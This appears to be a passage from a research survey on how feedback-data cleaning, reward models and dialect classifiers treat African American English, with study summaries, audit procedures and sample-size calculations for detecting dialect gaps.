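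Estimates of the share of mislabeled examples vary widely by dataset and method. Pan, Yang and colleagues (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labeling errors, on five datasets. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of Anthropic-HH and 47.8% of SHP. Using a different method, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, 2025) estimated about 25% for Anthropic-HH.

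Part of the difference may come from what each team counted. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for Anthropic-HH, exactly twice the number of pairs in its training set, so they seem to have assessed each answer separately. A rejected answer can be good and still lose to a better one, and a program that assesses one answer at a time could wrongly flag that as an error.

Fujisawa and colleagues also read some of the pairs their method flagged. In many, the prompt was one a chatbot should refuse, but both answers complied, so people had no good way to rank them. As with the vague prompts in HelpSteer2, the labelers weren't necessarily careless.

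The method does find errors when they are random. In a test on film reviews with 40% of the labels reversed at random, 93% of the labels it flagged were reversed ones. But random reversals affect every kind of prompt equally, while AAE speakers who read *be* differently from everyone else would disagree on a small set of prompts, and always in the same direction. A method that learns what most of the data looks like could therefore flag their labels as errors even if every one is right.

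Cleaning improves models by the usual measures. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 judged the resulting models better under every training method they tried. Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the pairs works best. But in their own tests of the two methods for which they varied the share, the best share ranged from 10% to 40% depending on the dataset, and on UltraFeedback, cleaning by reward gap scored worse than no cleaning at every setting.

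Cleaning can also benefit dialect speakers. If a dataset has only 50 pairs with AAE prompts, ten careless labels among them can do a lot of damage because there are few others to outweigh them. A team that stopped checking labels would leave those ten in place.

### What to do with a suspect label

The safest labels to discard are those of people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats before judging a labeler. They estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost. They also recommend an "unsure" option with no penalty for using it. This would help with AAE in particular, since a labeler who doesn't understand a complaint could say so instead of guessing.

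A second check from the same paper is to reword an item and see whether the person's rating changes. A team could adapt it to dialect by showing a labeler the same two answers in two sessions, first with an AAE prompt and later with its standard English version. AAE speakers would first confirm that the two prompts mean the same thing. A labeler whose choices keep changing between the versions either misreads AAE or reacts to it, which repeating identical items would not reveal. The team could give that labeler a gloss, or send AAE prompts to someone else and keep the rest of the labeler's work.

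When a model or committee of models flags a label on an AAE prompt, the team should have a second AAE speaker review the label before removing it, and should never reverse it automatically. This need not take much work. If AAE were as rare in a team's data as in WildChat, an AAE detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would select about 1,100 of 100,000 pairs. If the cleaning method flagged 30% of those, the second speaker would have about 340 pairs to read.

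## Training reward models and chat models on the cleaned data

After cleaning the data, a team trains a reward model on the labels it kept, or trains the chat model on them directly with DPO. If the cleaning did damage, the reward model should rank answers to dialect speakers less accurately, or the chat model should serve those speakers worse. Several studies have found such differences in finished models, but tracing them to cleaning is much harder because models can pick up the same bias at other stages of training.

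### Seventeen reward models on converted text

Mire and colleagues took the preference pairs in RewardBench and removed those containing code, since rewriting a programming keyword would break the program. This left 1,843 pairs. They then used software to convert every prompt and answer into AAE, applying ten grammar rules from *VALUE* and ten rules that respell words to reflect AAE pronunciation. AAE speakers had earlier judged each grammar rule accurate at least 91.4% of the time. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated respelled text 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

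On average, the 17 reward models scored the better answer higher in 78% of pairs in standard English and 74% in African American English (AAE). Every model did worse in AAE, by one to seven points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Increasing model size didn't reduce the drop in the InternLM2 family, where accuracy fell four points at both 1.8 billion and 20 billion parameters.

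Some of the new errors were dangerous. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in standard English but below it in AAE. The conversion rules left another prompt, "Can you tell me how to kill the lights in my room?", unchanged, so only the answers differed between the two versions. In AAE, the model scored a refusal to help with "killing lights" above instructions for using a light switch.

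The conversion software may have caused other errors. It turned "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5" into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and one model then gave a higher score to the wrong answer, "22.5". Dropping "is" between two numbers makes the sentence hard for anybody to read, and few people type "ba" for "by". Other converted answers contain "infermation" and "inclusify". The study did not include ordinary misspellings as a control, so the four-point drop may combine the effects of dialect and odd spelling.

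### Do reward models score AAE lower?

Mire and colleagues also compared the raw scores of standard and AAE versions of the same text. On the converted RewardBench text, all 17 models scored the standard version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (0.8 counts as large). They repeated the test on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAE tweets and their standard versions. On these pairs, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference.

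A weakness of the human-written pairs is that they have no prompts, so the reward models had to score standalone tweets as if they were responses. The three models that most favoured AAE were all trained with DPO. These models score a text by summing over its words, so length as well as dialect can affect the score.

In a third test, all 17 models scored the standard reply to AAE prompts higher than the AAE reply, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85, compared with 0.39 to 0.96 for standard prompts. For 13 of the models, the preference was a little weaker after an AAE prompt, but the effect size never fell by more than 0.11. The user's dialect therefore made little difference to which reply scored higher.

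The models' preference for standard replies would often match what AAE speakers want, since many of them want such replies, but it would work against anyone who had asked for AAE. The test can't show how the models would score natural AAE, because software had converted the replies into AAE, with spellings like "deh".

### Ten reward models on one answer

For *The Dialect Tax*, Yang tested ten mostly newer reward models from Skywork, QRM and Ai2, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The answer stayed the same and only the prompt changed. Each model scored the correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once after the standard wording and once after an AAE speaker's rewrite. The gap is:

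Δr = r(standard prompt, answer) − r(AAE prompt, same answer)

Eight of the ten models had an average gap that differed significantly from zero. Five of those scored the answer higher after the standard prompt and three after the AAE prompt. The direction also depended on the kind of problem:

| Kind of problem | Average Δr across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
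| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All of these effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Two reward models from Ai2 also had gaps in opposite directions, although both build on Llama 8B. The gap was +0.41 for the one that started from the base model and −0.19 for the one that started from the instruction-tuned version.

The gaps are hard to interpret because the standard and AAE versions of a problem are different prompts. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change how a reward model ranks those answers, so training on preference pairs puts little constraint on that amount. A gap of +0.43 might mean that the model understands the AAE version less well, or it might have no effect on any ranking.

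Yang also tested single tokens, the words and pieces of words into which models divide text. Each reward model scored tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" In nine of the ten models, tokens found only in the AAE texts scored higher than tokens found only in the standard ones, and the tenth showed almost no difference. The models therefore don't simply score AAE vocabulary lower. However, the two groups of tokens also differ in meaning. The AAE group includes "Lil" and the standard group includes "Calculate", which may score low on this question for reasons that have nothing to do with dialect.

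### Reconciling the two studies

| | Mire and colleagues | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Prompt and answers together, or the answer alone | The prompt alone |
| AAE text | Software conversions, plus human-written pairs without prompts | Reasoning problems that AAE speakers rewrote |
| Models | 17 open models from 2024 or earlier | Ten open models, mostly newer |
| Measure | Which of two answers scores higher, and raw scores | The raw score of one correct answer |
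| Result | Lower accuracy in AAE; standard answers score higher in converted text only | Small gaps that change direction with the task |

These results are compatible, since a model may score answers converted to AAE lower and still treat AAE prompts no worse on average. The evidence that reward models consistently penalize AAE is weak, because the penalty disappeared when people had written the text, and the effect of an AAE prompt changed direction from task to task.

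The evidence for instability is better. Twelve of 17 models ranked answers less accurately after a change of language variety, and eight of ten gave the same answer a different score. Instability can harm AAE speakers even if it has no consistent direction. Suppose correct and incorrect rankings push the chat model equally hard in opposite directions. At 78% accuracy the net push is 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56, and at 74% it is 0.48, so the chat model would learn about a seventh less from each AAE example. Instability also affects teams that use reward models to check labels.

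Neither study reports the case closest to real preference data, in which a person writes the prompt in AAE and a model writes both answers in standard English. Testing it would take a few hundred AAE prompts and labels from AAE speakers.

### What a training step on AAE text would change

The gradient of a text is the set of small changes that one training step on it would make to a model's weights. Yang calculated the gradients of the same reasoning problems for nine base language models, which had only been pretrained. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two gradients match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

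| Compared with a standard problem | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated standard problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Training on two different problems in standard English would thus change a model in more similar ways than training on the AAE and standard versions of the same problem. The models also predicted AAE less accurately. Their average loss per token was 0.56 higher than on standard English, which means they gave AAE tokens about 57% as much probability on average.

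The comparison with unrelated problems may exaggerate the contrast, because those problems come from the same benchmark and share its multiple-choice format and stock phrases, which could make their gradients more alike. A different gradient also isn't necessarily worse. A model that has seen little AAE has more to learn from it, and learning it should change different weights.

These gradients come from predicting the next word, not from preference training, and Yang trained no models. If the result carries over to preference training, a model trained on AAE complaints normalized into standard English would learn something quite different from a model trained on the originals, even if every rewrite kept the meaning.

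### Chat models before and after alignment

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares nine open models at successive stages of training, whereas most tests cover only the final chat model. It starts with two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which developers had turned into chat models by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then preference training.

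The test used transcripts of a word game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. One player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other has to guess it. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and had the model supply the word. The base models managed this about 5% of the time (Llama 2) or 8% (Mistral), with little difference between the three varieties. Fine-tuning Mistral raised accuracy by the following numbers of points:

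| Fine-tuned model | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

Accuracy rose for every variety of English tested, but it rose most for American English, and the gap between varieties grew from about one point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference training then changed accuracy much less. It significantly raised accuracy for American English in one model, Zephyr, and had no significant effect in another, Starling.

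Fine-tuning may have revealed some of this gap instead of creating it, because a model that can hardly play the game will score poorly in every variety, which hides any difference between them. The transcripts also record different conversations, so the hints may differ in difficulty or in the cultural knowledge they require. The study has limited relevance to human feedback, since GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for three of the four chat models. Llama 2 Chat learned from people's preferences, but Meta hasn't released the version from just before that stage. The study also didn't include AAE.

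A reward model's bias doesn't always reach the chat model. In another experiment, Ryan and colleagues used Starling's reward model to score countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American public opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the chat model trained with that reward model didn't adopt the ranking, and stayed close to its base model. They think this is because a reward can't steer a model on questions that don't come up in training.

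The same may apply to AAE. A reward model that misinterprets AAE prompts can do damage only when a prompt is in AAE. Such prompts are rare in preference data, so the chat model would keep most of what it learned about AAE in pretraining, good or bad. The preference for answers in standard English could have a wider effect, because it can discourage an AAE reply to any prompt.

### What models associate with AAE speakers

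A chat model could answer an AAE speaker's question correctly and still associate AAE with bad qualities. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues introduced the usual test for this in 2024. They adapted an experiment that sociolinguists have used since 1960, in which people hear the same words in two accents and describe the speakers. In the language model version, the prompt quotes a tweet in AAE or standard English and continues with words such as "He is". The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to different adjectives.

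*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) recounts the results of Hofmann and colleagues' tests. Most of the models associated African American English (AAE) with traits more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt named the race, the associations were more favourable. Larger models did no better, and preference training widened the gap between the models' associations with the dialect and with the named race. But Hofmann and colleagues tested existing models, so they couldn't vary the training.

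Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did vary it. They applied three preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B and ran the test before and after. For matched texts, their score for a trait t is:

q(t) = average of log [ P(t, given the AAE text) / P(t, given the standard text) ]

A positive score means that the model associates the trait more with AAE. Before preference training, Llama 3 associated very bad and very good traits with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. That pattern remained after training with all three methods, with three passes over the data instead of one, and with two other preference datasets.

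The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 examples from the Anthropic-HH preference data into AAE. They then did two more training runs, one on the translations alone and one on a half-and-half mix. The table shows how the trait scores changed after DPO.

| Training | Average change in q | Standard deviation across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original data | 0.175 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3, AAE translation | 0.157 | 0.020 |
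| Llama 3, half of each | 0.106 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned before DPO | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, original data | 0.044 | 0.003 |

A change of 0.175 means that the average trait became about 19% more probable after AAE text, relative to standard text. The small standard deviations show that the probabilities of good and bad traits changed by almost the same amount, so the model's associations with AAE speakers hardly became more positive or negative overall. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made these associations harder to change.

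The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, using preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness that did not target dialect. Meta's chat version of Llama 3, which had far more training, showed a flatter pattern, but it associated most traits of every kind with standard English. Heavier training can therefore change the associations without necessarily improving them.

Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models with 260 statements in four varieties: standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts asked about a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives such as "shady" were about 17% more probable after AAE, about 13% more probable after Pidgin and about 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English. All ten models made negative adjectives more probable for a roommate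 who used AAE.

The effects are small, with none of these averages above about 0.2 standard deviations. In a baseline that replaced the dialect text with a trivial difference, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the scores moved only modestly less. Pidgin also made positive adjectives more probable, and for roommates it raised both "loud" and "quiet". This looks more like uncertainty in the model's predictions than a coherent stereotype. The study measured adjective probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the models would reject a tenant or give an AAE speaker a worse answer.

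### Separating the causes

Of the possible sources of bias, pretraining has the strongest evidence. Base models already predict AAE less well, and the associations that Barnhart and colleagues measured existed before preference training. Abdullah and Orji found that the varieties with the highest perplexity also drew the most negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92 across only four varieties.

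*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pretraining data can change which variety of a language a model favours. The study compared the probabilities that five models gave to the same sentence in different varieties of Arabic. Four models favoured Modern Standard Arabic over Egyptian Arabic. The exception was NileChat, whose developers had continued its pretraining on Egyptian text. But NileChat still favoured the prestigious dialect of Cairo over the Sa'idi dialect of Upper Egypt about 80% of the time. The added Egyptian text seems to have helped mainly speakers whose dialect was already well represented online. A team that collects AAE should likewise check which AAE speakers its data comes from.

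**Tokenization**, the splitting of text into tokens, looks like a smaller cause. AAE tweets need about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. When Yang made nine models read single characters instead, the accuracy gap between the varieties widened in five and narrowed in four.

**Supervised fine-tuning** is where the gap grew most in the word-game test, subject to the doubts about the base models' very low scores.

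Mire and colleagues suggest that the models are less accurate in AAE because preference data in AAE is scarce. If scarcity were the main cause, the models whose training data scored lowest on the AAE classifier should have lost the most accuracy. There is only slight evidence of this. The three models whose data averaged 0.05 lost two, five and six points, and the one at 0.08 lost one, but a model at 0.07 lost seven. The scores cover too narrow a range for the comparison to show much either way.

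Annotators could pass on their own English or their judgments of other people's English. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for traces of Nigerian annotators in Meta's models. A large annotation company closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The two base models were about equally close to Nigerian English, measured by how often they used pairs of neighbouring words. After chat training, Llama 2 had moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions, as formal Nigerian English does.

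The evidence is circumstantial. Chooi infers that Nigerians worked on Llama 2 but has no record of it, and Meta changed other parts of the training between the two models. The American and Nigerian comparison texts also differ in kind. The word pairs that marked American English include "I was" and "and then", while those for Nigerian English include "such as" and "should be", so the measure may partly reflect the difference between storytelling and formal prose. Chooi proposes a cleaner test, in which annotators from different countries train copies of the same model.

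Cleaning has the least evidence, and the most suggestive result concerns languages. Ryan and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data for Tülu 2, an English chat model, was 13.1% non-English by accident. UltraChat, another fine-tuning dataset, was 99.9% English, apparently because of stricter filtering. Of two models fine-tuned from Mistral, the one trained on UltraChat got worse at answering questions in most of the nine languages tested. The other, OpenChat, whose data shared sources with Tülu's, improved markedly. A language filter that removed useful text could explain this difference, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

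These causes also affect each other. Cleaning can make AAE scarcer, and annotators who misread AAE can cause a team to discard correct labels. But cleaning can't explain all of the scarcity. AAE features are already rare in WildChat before any of these filters run, so a model trained on every message would still see very little AAE.

### An experiment that would isolate cleaning

None of these studies trained the same model on the same feedback with and without cleaning. The two reward-model studies and the studies of housing adjectives and Arabic tested finished models. Ryan et al. and Chooi compared models that companies had already released, and had no control over how the data was cleaned.

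Barnhart and colleagues came closest, because they translated the preference data into AAE and kept its labels, which is roughly normalization in reverse. But they used GPT-3.5 to write the AAE, translated the answers as well as the prompts, and measured stereotypes instead of answer quality.

A direct experiment would start with feedback from people who report speaking AAE and from people who don't. AAE speakers would need to supply perhaps 10% of it, since at the rates found in ordinary logs any effect would be too small to detect. The researchers would then train copies of one model on six versions of the data:

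| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Uncleaned | The baseline |
| Filtered for language, toxicity and quality | Loss of messages |
| Normalized into standard English | Loss of meaning |
| Normalized, then filtered | Whether rewriting saves messages from the filters |
| Suspect labels removed | Loss of AAE speakers' judgments |
| Random deletion at the same rate for both groups | The effect of simply having less data |

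The random deletion should remove as many messages in total as the filters do. Without this comparison, a drop in accuracy after filtering might only mean that the model had less data to learn from. Each version of the data needs several training runs, because even runs on identical data differ somewhat.

AAE speakers would write and label the test prompts, and other people would do the same in standard English. The main result would be a difference between two differences:

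D = (accuracy lost to cleaning in AAE) − (accuracy lost to cleaning in standard English)

If D is positive, AAE speakers lose more from cleaning. If D is zero, cleaning may still be bad, but equally bad for both groups. If both losses are negative, cleaning helps both groups, and D shows which gains more.

The test set would have to be fairly large. Suppose that on 15% of pairs, exactly one of two reward models is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point loss of accuracy on AAE, the size Mire and colleagues found, we would need about 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.04² ≈ 735 test pairs. Detecting a D of four points would take about twice as many in each variety.

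Starting with reward models takes fewer resources, but testing them alone isn't enough, since Starling's chat model didn't reproduce its reward model's ranking of countries. The researchers should therefore also train chat models on each version of the data and have AAE speakers rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Repeating the experiment with AAE at its natural share would show whether feedback today contains enough AAE for cleaning to make a difference.

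## Auditing the pipeline for dialect differences

An audit costs much less than a training experiment, because most of it only follows messages through the existing pipeline and records what each step does to them. A team can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages before extraction, so that the audit covers complaints the extraction model overlooks. Add messages from recruited speakers of African American English (AAE), since a random sample will contain very few.
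2. Identify which messages are in which variety, or which people speak it.
3. Run the sample through the whole pipeline in order, and calculate each group's retention rate after every step.
4. Have AAE speakers compare originals with rewrites, and mix in rewritten standard English messages so that there is something to compare the error rate with.
5. Give every classifier and reward model the same content in both varieties, and count how often its decision changes.
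6. Where a step looks harmful, train one model with it and one without it, and compare how well they serve each group.

### Interpreting a retention gap

If a filter keeps fewer AAE messages, its decisions may still be correct, since one group could have sent more spam. To find out, somebody has to read a sample of what the filter discarded. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* reports such a check. The language identifier langid.py classed 13.2% of tweets from users with a strongly African American vocabulary as non-English, compared with 7.6% from users with a strongly white one. The researchers then read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. Nearly all the rejections were mistakes, so the difference between the groups was a difference in error rates.

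Length can also produce a gap. In the same study, the tweets that scored highest for African American language averaged 7.1 words, compared with 9.4 across all score bands. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of short messages and 95% of long ones, regardless of dialect. If 60% of the dialect messages are short but only 40% of the standard ones are, it will keep 86% of the dialect messages and 89% of the standard ones. Comparing messages within each length group would make the gap disappear, but dialect speakers would still lose more of their feedback. The team should fix how the filter treats short messages.

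### The weakest link: identifying dialect

Every retention rate depends on sorting messages into the right groups, and this is the least reliable part of an audit. Many studies, including those by Mire and colleagues and Deas and colleagues, use the classifier from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Its developers started with 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States had sent in 2013 with their location attached. They looked up the census area for each tweet, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and noted what shares of the residents were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. The model then learned a vocabulary for each of the four groups. To decide whether a word in a tweet belongs to group k, it multiplies how typical the word is of that group's vocabulary by

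(nₖ + 10πₖ) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, nₖ is how many of them the model currently assigns to group k, and πₖ is that group's share of the population where the author tweets. For a nine-word tweet from an area that is half Black, with two of the other eight words assigned to the Black group, the result is (2 + 5) / (8 + 10) ≈ 0.39. The neighbourhood contributes more to this result than the other words do. A chat message has no census area attached, so the classifier can use only the words.

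It also processes words one at a time, so it can't detect the missing verb in "he nice" and treats "It be mixing up my dates" as six ordinary words. Its best clues are spellings people used in 2013, such as "iont" ("I don't") and "talmbout" ("talking about"). The developers call the neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" for who the author is. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) found demographic confounds in this kind of data and left open how well it represents people by race and class.

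The classifier picks up some grammar indirectly. Habitual *be* before a verb was about 12 times as common in tweets from users with strongly African American vocabulary as in tweets from users with strongly white vocabulary. But the three AAE constructions the developers checked were most frequent in tweets scoring between 0.7 and 0.8, and became rarer above 0.8.

The problem is much worse on web pages. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers look for AAE features in 1,054 documents that the classifier had labeled AAE in versions of the web collection C4.

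| Classifier's AAE score | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was right less often as its confidence rose. Many of the documents without AAE features were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Others were in different varieties, including Hawaiian Creole. The speakers read only about 100 documents from the top confidence band, so its 23.0% figure could be off by eight points either way, which is still less than the gap between the top and lowest bands.

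Researchers often use a cut-off of 0.8 to be safe. In C4, this cut-off would select 1,042 documents, and at the rates in the table, about 310 of them would contain AAE features. It would also exclude about 99% of the documents that contain AAE features and score at least 0.5.

Suppose a filter keeps 90% of standard messages and 80% of AAE ones, but only 23% of the messages labeled AAE are actually AAE. If the rest pass at the standard rate, the measured retention rate for AAE will be 87.7%, and the gap will appear to be about two points instead of ten. If the rest are lists of search terms and the filter keeps only 60% of those, the measured rate will be 64.6%, and the gap will appear to be about 25 points. A team can't correct for this error unless it knows what the mislabeled messages are.

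It also weakens the finding that 13 of 16 filters scored AAE web pages lower, because Deas and colleagues selected those pages with a cut-off of 0.8. The pages came from a different collection, though, and the classifier may do better or worse there. It may also do better on chat messages, which are more like tweets than web pages are. Even so, a team should have AAE speakers check a few hundred of the classifier's labels before relying on them.

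On the interview excerpts that De Timmerman and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning detected AAE grammar better than a specialist classifier trained on the same collection of interviews, with an average F1 score of 0.91 compared with 0.73. But their data also suggests that even perfect detection of these features would miss some AAE speakers, because short passages of their speech often contain none. The excerpts were five turns long and came from conversations between AAE speakers and a Black interviewer they knew well, yet 37 of the 100 contained none of the five AAE features that a linguist looked for. At most 106 of the 500 single turns contained one.

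A perfect detector of these dialect features would miss roughly four in five turns of relaxed conversation among people who are likely to use African American English (AAE). One annotator, who did not speak AAE, did all the labeling, so the exact counts could change. Some of the turns are also the interviewers'. Even so, the detector could miss many typed complaints, since a complaint is usually a single turn and its writer may be less relaxed.

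### Asking people which varieties they speak

Self-report includes the speakers whom a detector misses, and it shows whether AAE speakers lose more of their feedback, whatever variety they typed it in. A detector, or an AAE speaker reading the messages, shows whether text in AAE is lost. If most AAE speakers write standard English to the chatbot, a filter could delete nearly every message with a habitual *be* and still produce almost no gap between AAE speakers and other users. The audit should therefore report both measures.

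Asking people about their language raises privacy concerns because their answers can suggest their race. Linking those answers to complaints about appointments and medicines creates a new sensitive dataset. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAE without the consent and involvement of its speakers may increase privacy risks. Volunteers may also differ from other users, since people who distrust the company have good reason not to answer.

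Lin and colleagues did not require their 13 AAE-speaking writers to disclose personal details. Eleven gave some anyway, but the researchers acknowledge that the policy made it harder to study how a writer's background affects the writing. A paid panel seems the best compromise for an audit. The company can ask a few hundred people who know the study's purpose about their dialect, instead of asking every user. The analysts need only a code for each person, and they can avoid publishing figures for very small groups.

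### Rule-generated or human-written dialect

A paired-text test doesn't require the team to identify dialect, because they know which version is which, but they still need a source for the text. Software can convert thousands of messages in minutes, and *VALUE* points out that rules also let a tester add one dialect feature at a time and see which ones cause problems.

Using rules to convert text into a dialect usually understates how much a model's scores drop on that dialect. Lin and colleagues tested this with ReDial, their set of reasoning problems that speakers of African American English had rewritten. They also converted the original problems by rule, applying a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the possible changes. Scores generally fell as more changes were applied, but even with all of them the drop was usually much smaller than with the human rewrites. Of the five models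 compared, only Phi-3-Mini did worse on the rule-generated text than on the human rewrites.

People rewriting text in African American English (AAE) change phrases as well as grammar. The word "up" was among those that best distinguished the human-written AAE from the originals, because writers told the model to "wrap it up" where the original told it to encode the answer, a change that no rule about verbs would produce. The frequency of these distinguishing words predicted GPT-4o's losses slightly better than the frequency of words from a list of well-known AAE features (correlations of −0.32 and −0.26).

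Dialect may not explain the whole difference. The writers were free to add fillers, and one rewrite of a dry programming task includes "Aight, Listen" and "feel me?" The human versions are therefore chattier as well as more dialectal. A third version, in equally chatty standard English, would separate the effect of dialect from that of chattiness, and a team that commissions its own pairs should include one.

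Language models that play the user are a poor substitute for real users in an audit because they would probably produce too little AAE and too little variety. When De Timmerman and colleagues had models continue the interviews, with no instructions about dialect, a classifier found AAE features in 5.0% to 7.5% of the model-written turns and in 14% of the real ones. Fifty continuations of the same conversation also shared most of their wording.

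It makes sense to use rules to find out which construction a filter reacts to, and human-written pairs to estimate how much that reaction matters. Few human-written pairs are available for reuse. Besides ReDial, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* lists 2,019 AAE tweets with standard versions by crowdworkers, and 346 texts with counterparts by AAE speakers. These aren't complaints to a chatbot, so a team will have to commission its own pairs.

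### How many messages an audit needs

For a comparison of two retention rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of messages needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. For rates of 85% and 90%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 680 messages per group.

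If one message in a thousand is in the dialect, the team must screen about 680,000 messages to find the roughly 680 it needs. A detector that catches every dialect message but wrongly flags 1% of the others would leave AAE speakers with about 7,500 messages to read. Most teams can't detect smaller gaps this way, because telling 88% from 90% takes about 3,800 messages per group, which means screening 3.8 million.

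The formula also assumes that messages are independent, but messages from one person tend to resemble each other. If everyone contributes ten messages and the correlation between one person's outcomes is 0.1, the required number of messages grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 1,300 per group. Collecting one complaint from each of 680 people is therefore more informative than collecting ten from each of 68.

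### McNemar's test for paired text

Paired text needs fewer messages, because each complaint serves as its own comparison. Suppose AAE speakers write 400 complaints in both varieties and a toxicity filter processes all 800 texts. These counts are invented:

| | AAE version kept | AAE version discarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard version kept** | 340 | 36 |
| **Standard version discarded** | 14 | 10 |

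The filter keeps 376 of the standard versions (94%) and 354 of the AAE versions (88.5%). McNemar's test ignores the 350 pairs that the filter treated alike and uses only the 50 where its decision changed. If variety made no difference, those changes should go in each direction about equally often. Call the two counts b and c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (36 − 14)² / 50 = 9.68

A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a split this uneven would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tests. If the counts had been 111 and 89, the gap between the two varieties would still have been 5.5 points, but χ² would have been only 2.42. A filter that reverses its decisions that often is erratic, but this test couldn't show that it is also biased.

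If fewer than about 25 decisions changed, the team should calculate the exact probability of the split, as for coin tosses. For example, 11 tosses of a fair coin will split 9 to 2 or more unevenly 6.5% of the time, so a 9 to 2 split is not significant at the 5% level. The team should also set a stricter threshold when it runs many tests, since one in 20 unbiased filters will fail at the 5% level by chance. Lin and colleagues and Yang both use McNemar's test with a threshold corrected for multiple tests.

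The same table works for a reward model if "kept" is replaced with "ranked the better answer first". A team should make a separate table for each kind of request, because an average can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. In Yang's tests of raw scores, such gaps nearly cancelled out, and the average across the four kinds of problem was only about 0.06.

It also helps to measure how often a classifier changes its label between two versions of a text in the same variety. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* accounts for such changes by counting only tweets that received the same label in two AAE versions and whose second version AAE speakers found natural. For Gemma, this lowered the share of pairs with different labels in AAE and standard English only slightly, from 15.1% to 13.4%.

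### Warning signs

Some patterns point to a particular fault before the team has a full explanation.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The retention gap appears only in short messages | The language identifier has too few letters to work with, or a length rule is removing them | Whether short standard messages with unusual spellings fail too |
| The gap appears only in messages with swearing or slang | A blocklist or toxicity filter is reacting to words, not grammar | Pairs that differ in grammar alone |
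| Complaints lose urgency after rewriting | The rewriter is changing register | Angry complaints in standard English, which should lose it too |
| Recurring faults become single faults after rewriting | The rewriter reads habitual *be* as *is* | Every rewrite of a sentence with *be* |
| AAE speakers fail quality checks only on AAE prompts | The answer key, or the models that vote on labels, misread AAE | The disputed labels, with a second AAE speaker |
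| The gap is large for messages a classifier flags, but absent for self-reported speakers | The classifier is flagging something else, or speakers are writing standard English | A sample of the flagged messages |
| Rule-generated dialect fails but human-written dialect passes | The software is producing spellings that nobody types | The failing texts, with AAE speakers |
| No step shows a gap, but AAE speakers send little feedback | The loss happens before the pipeline starts | Interviews with people who stopped using the product |

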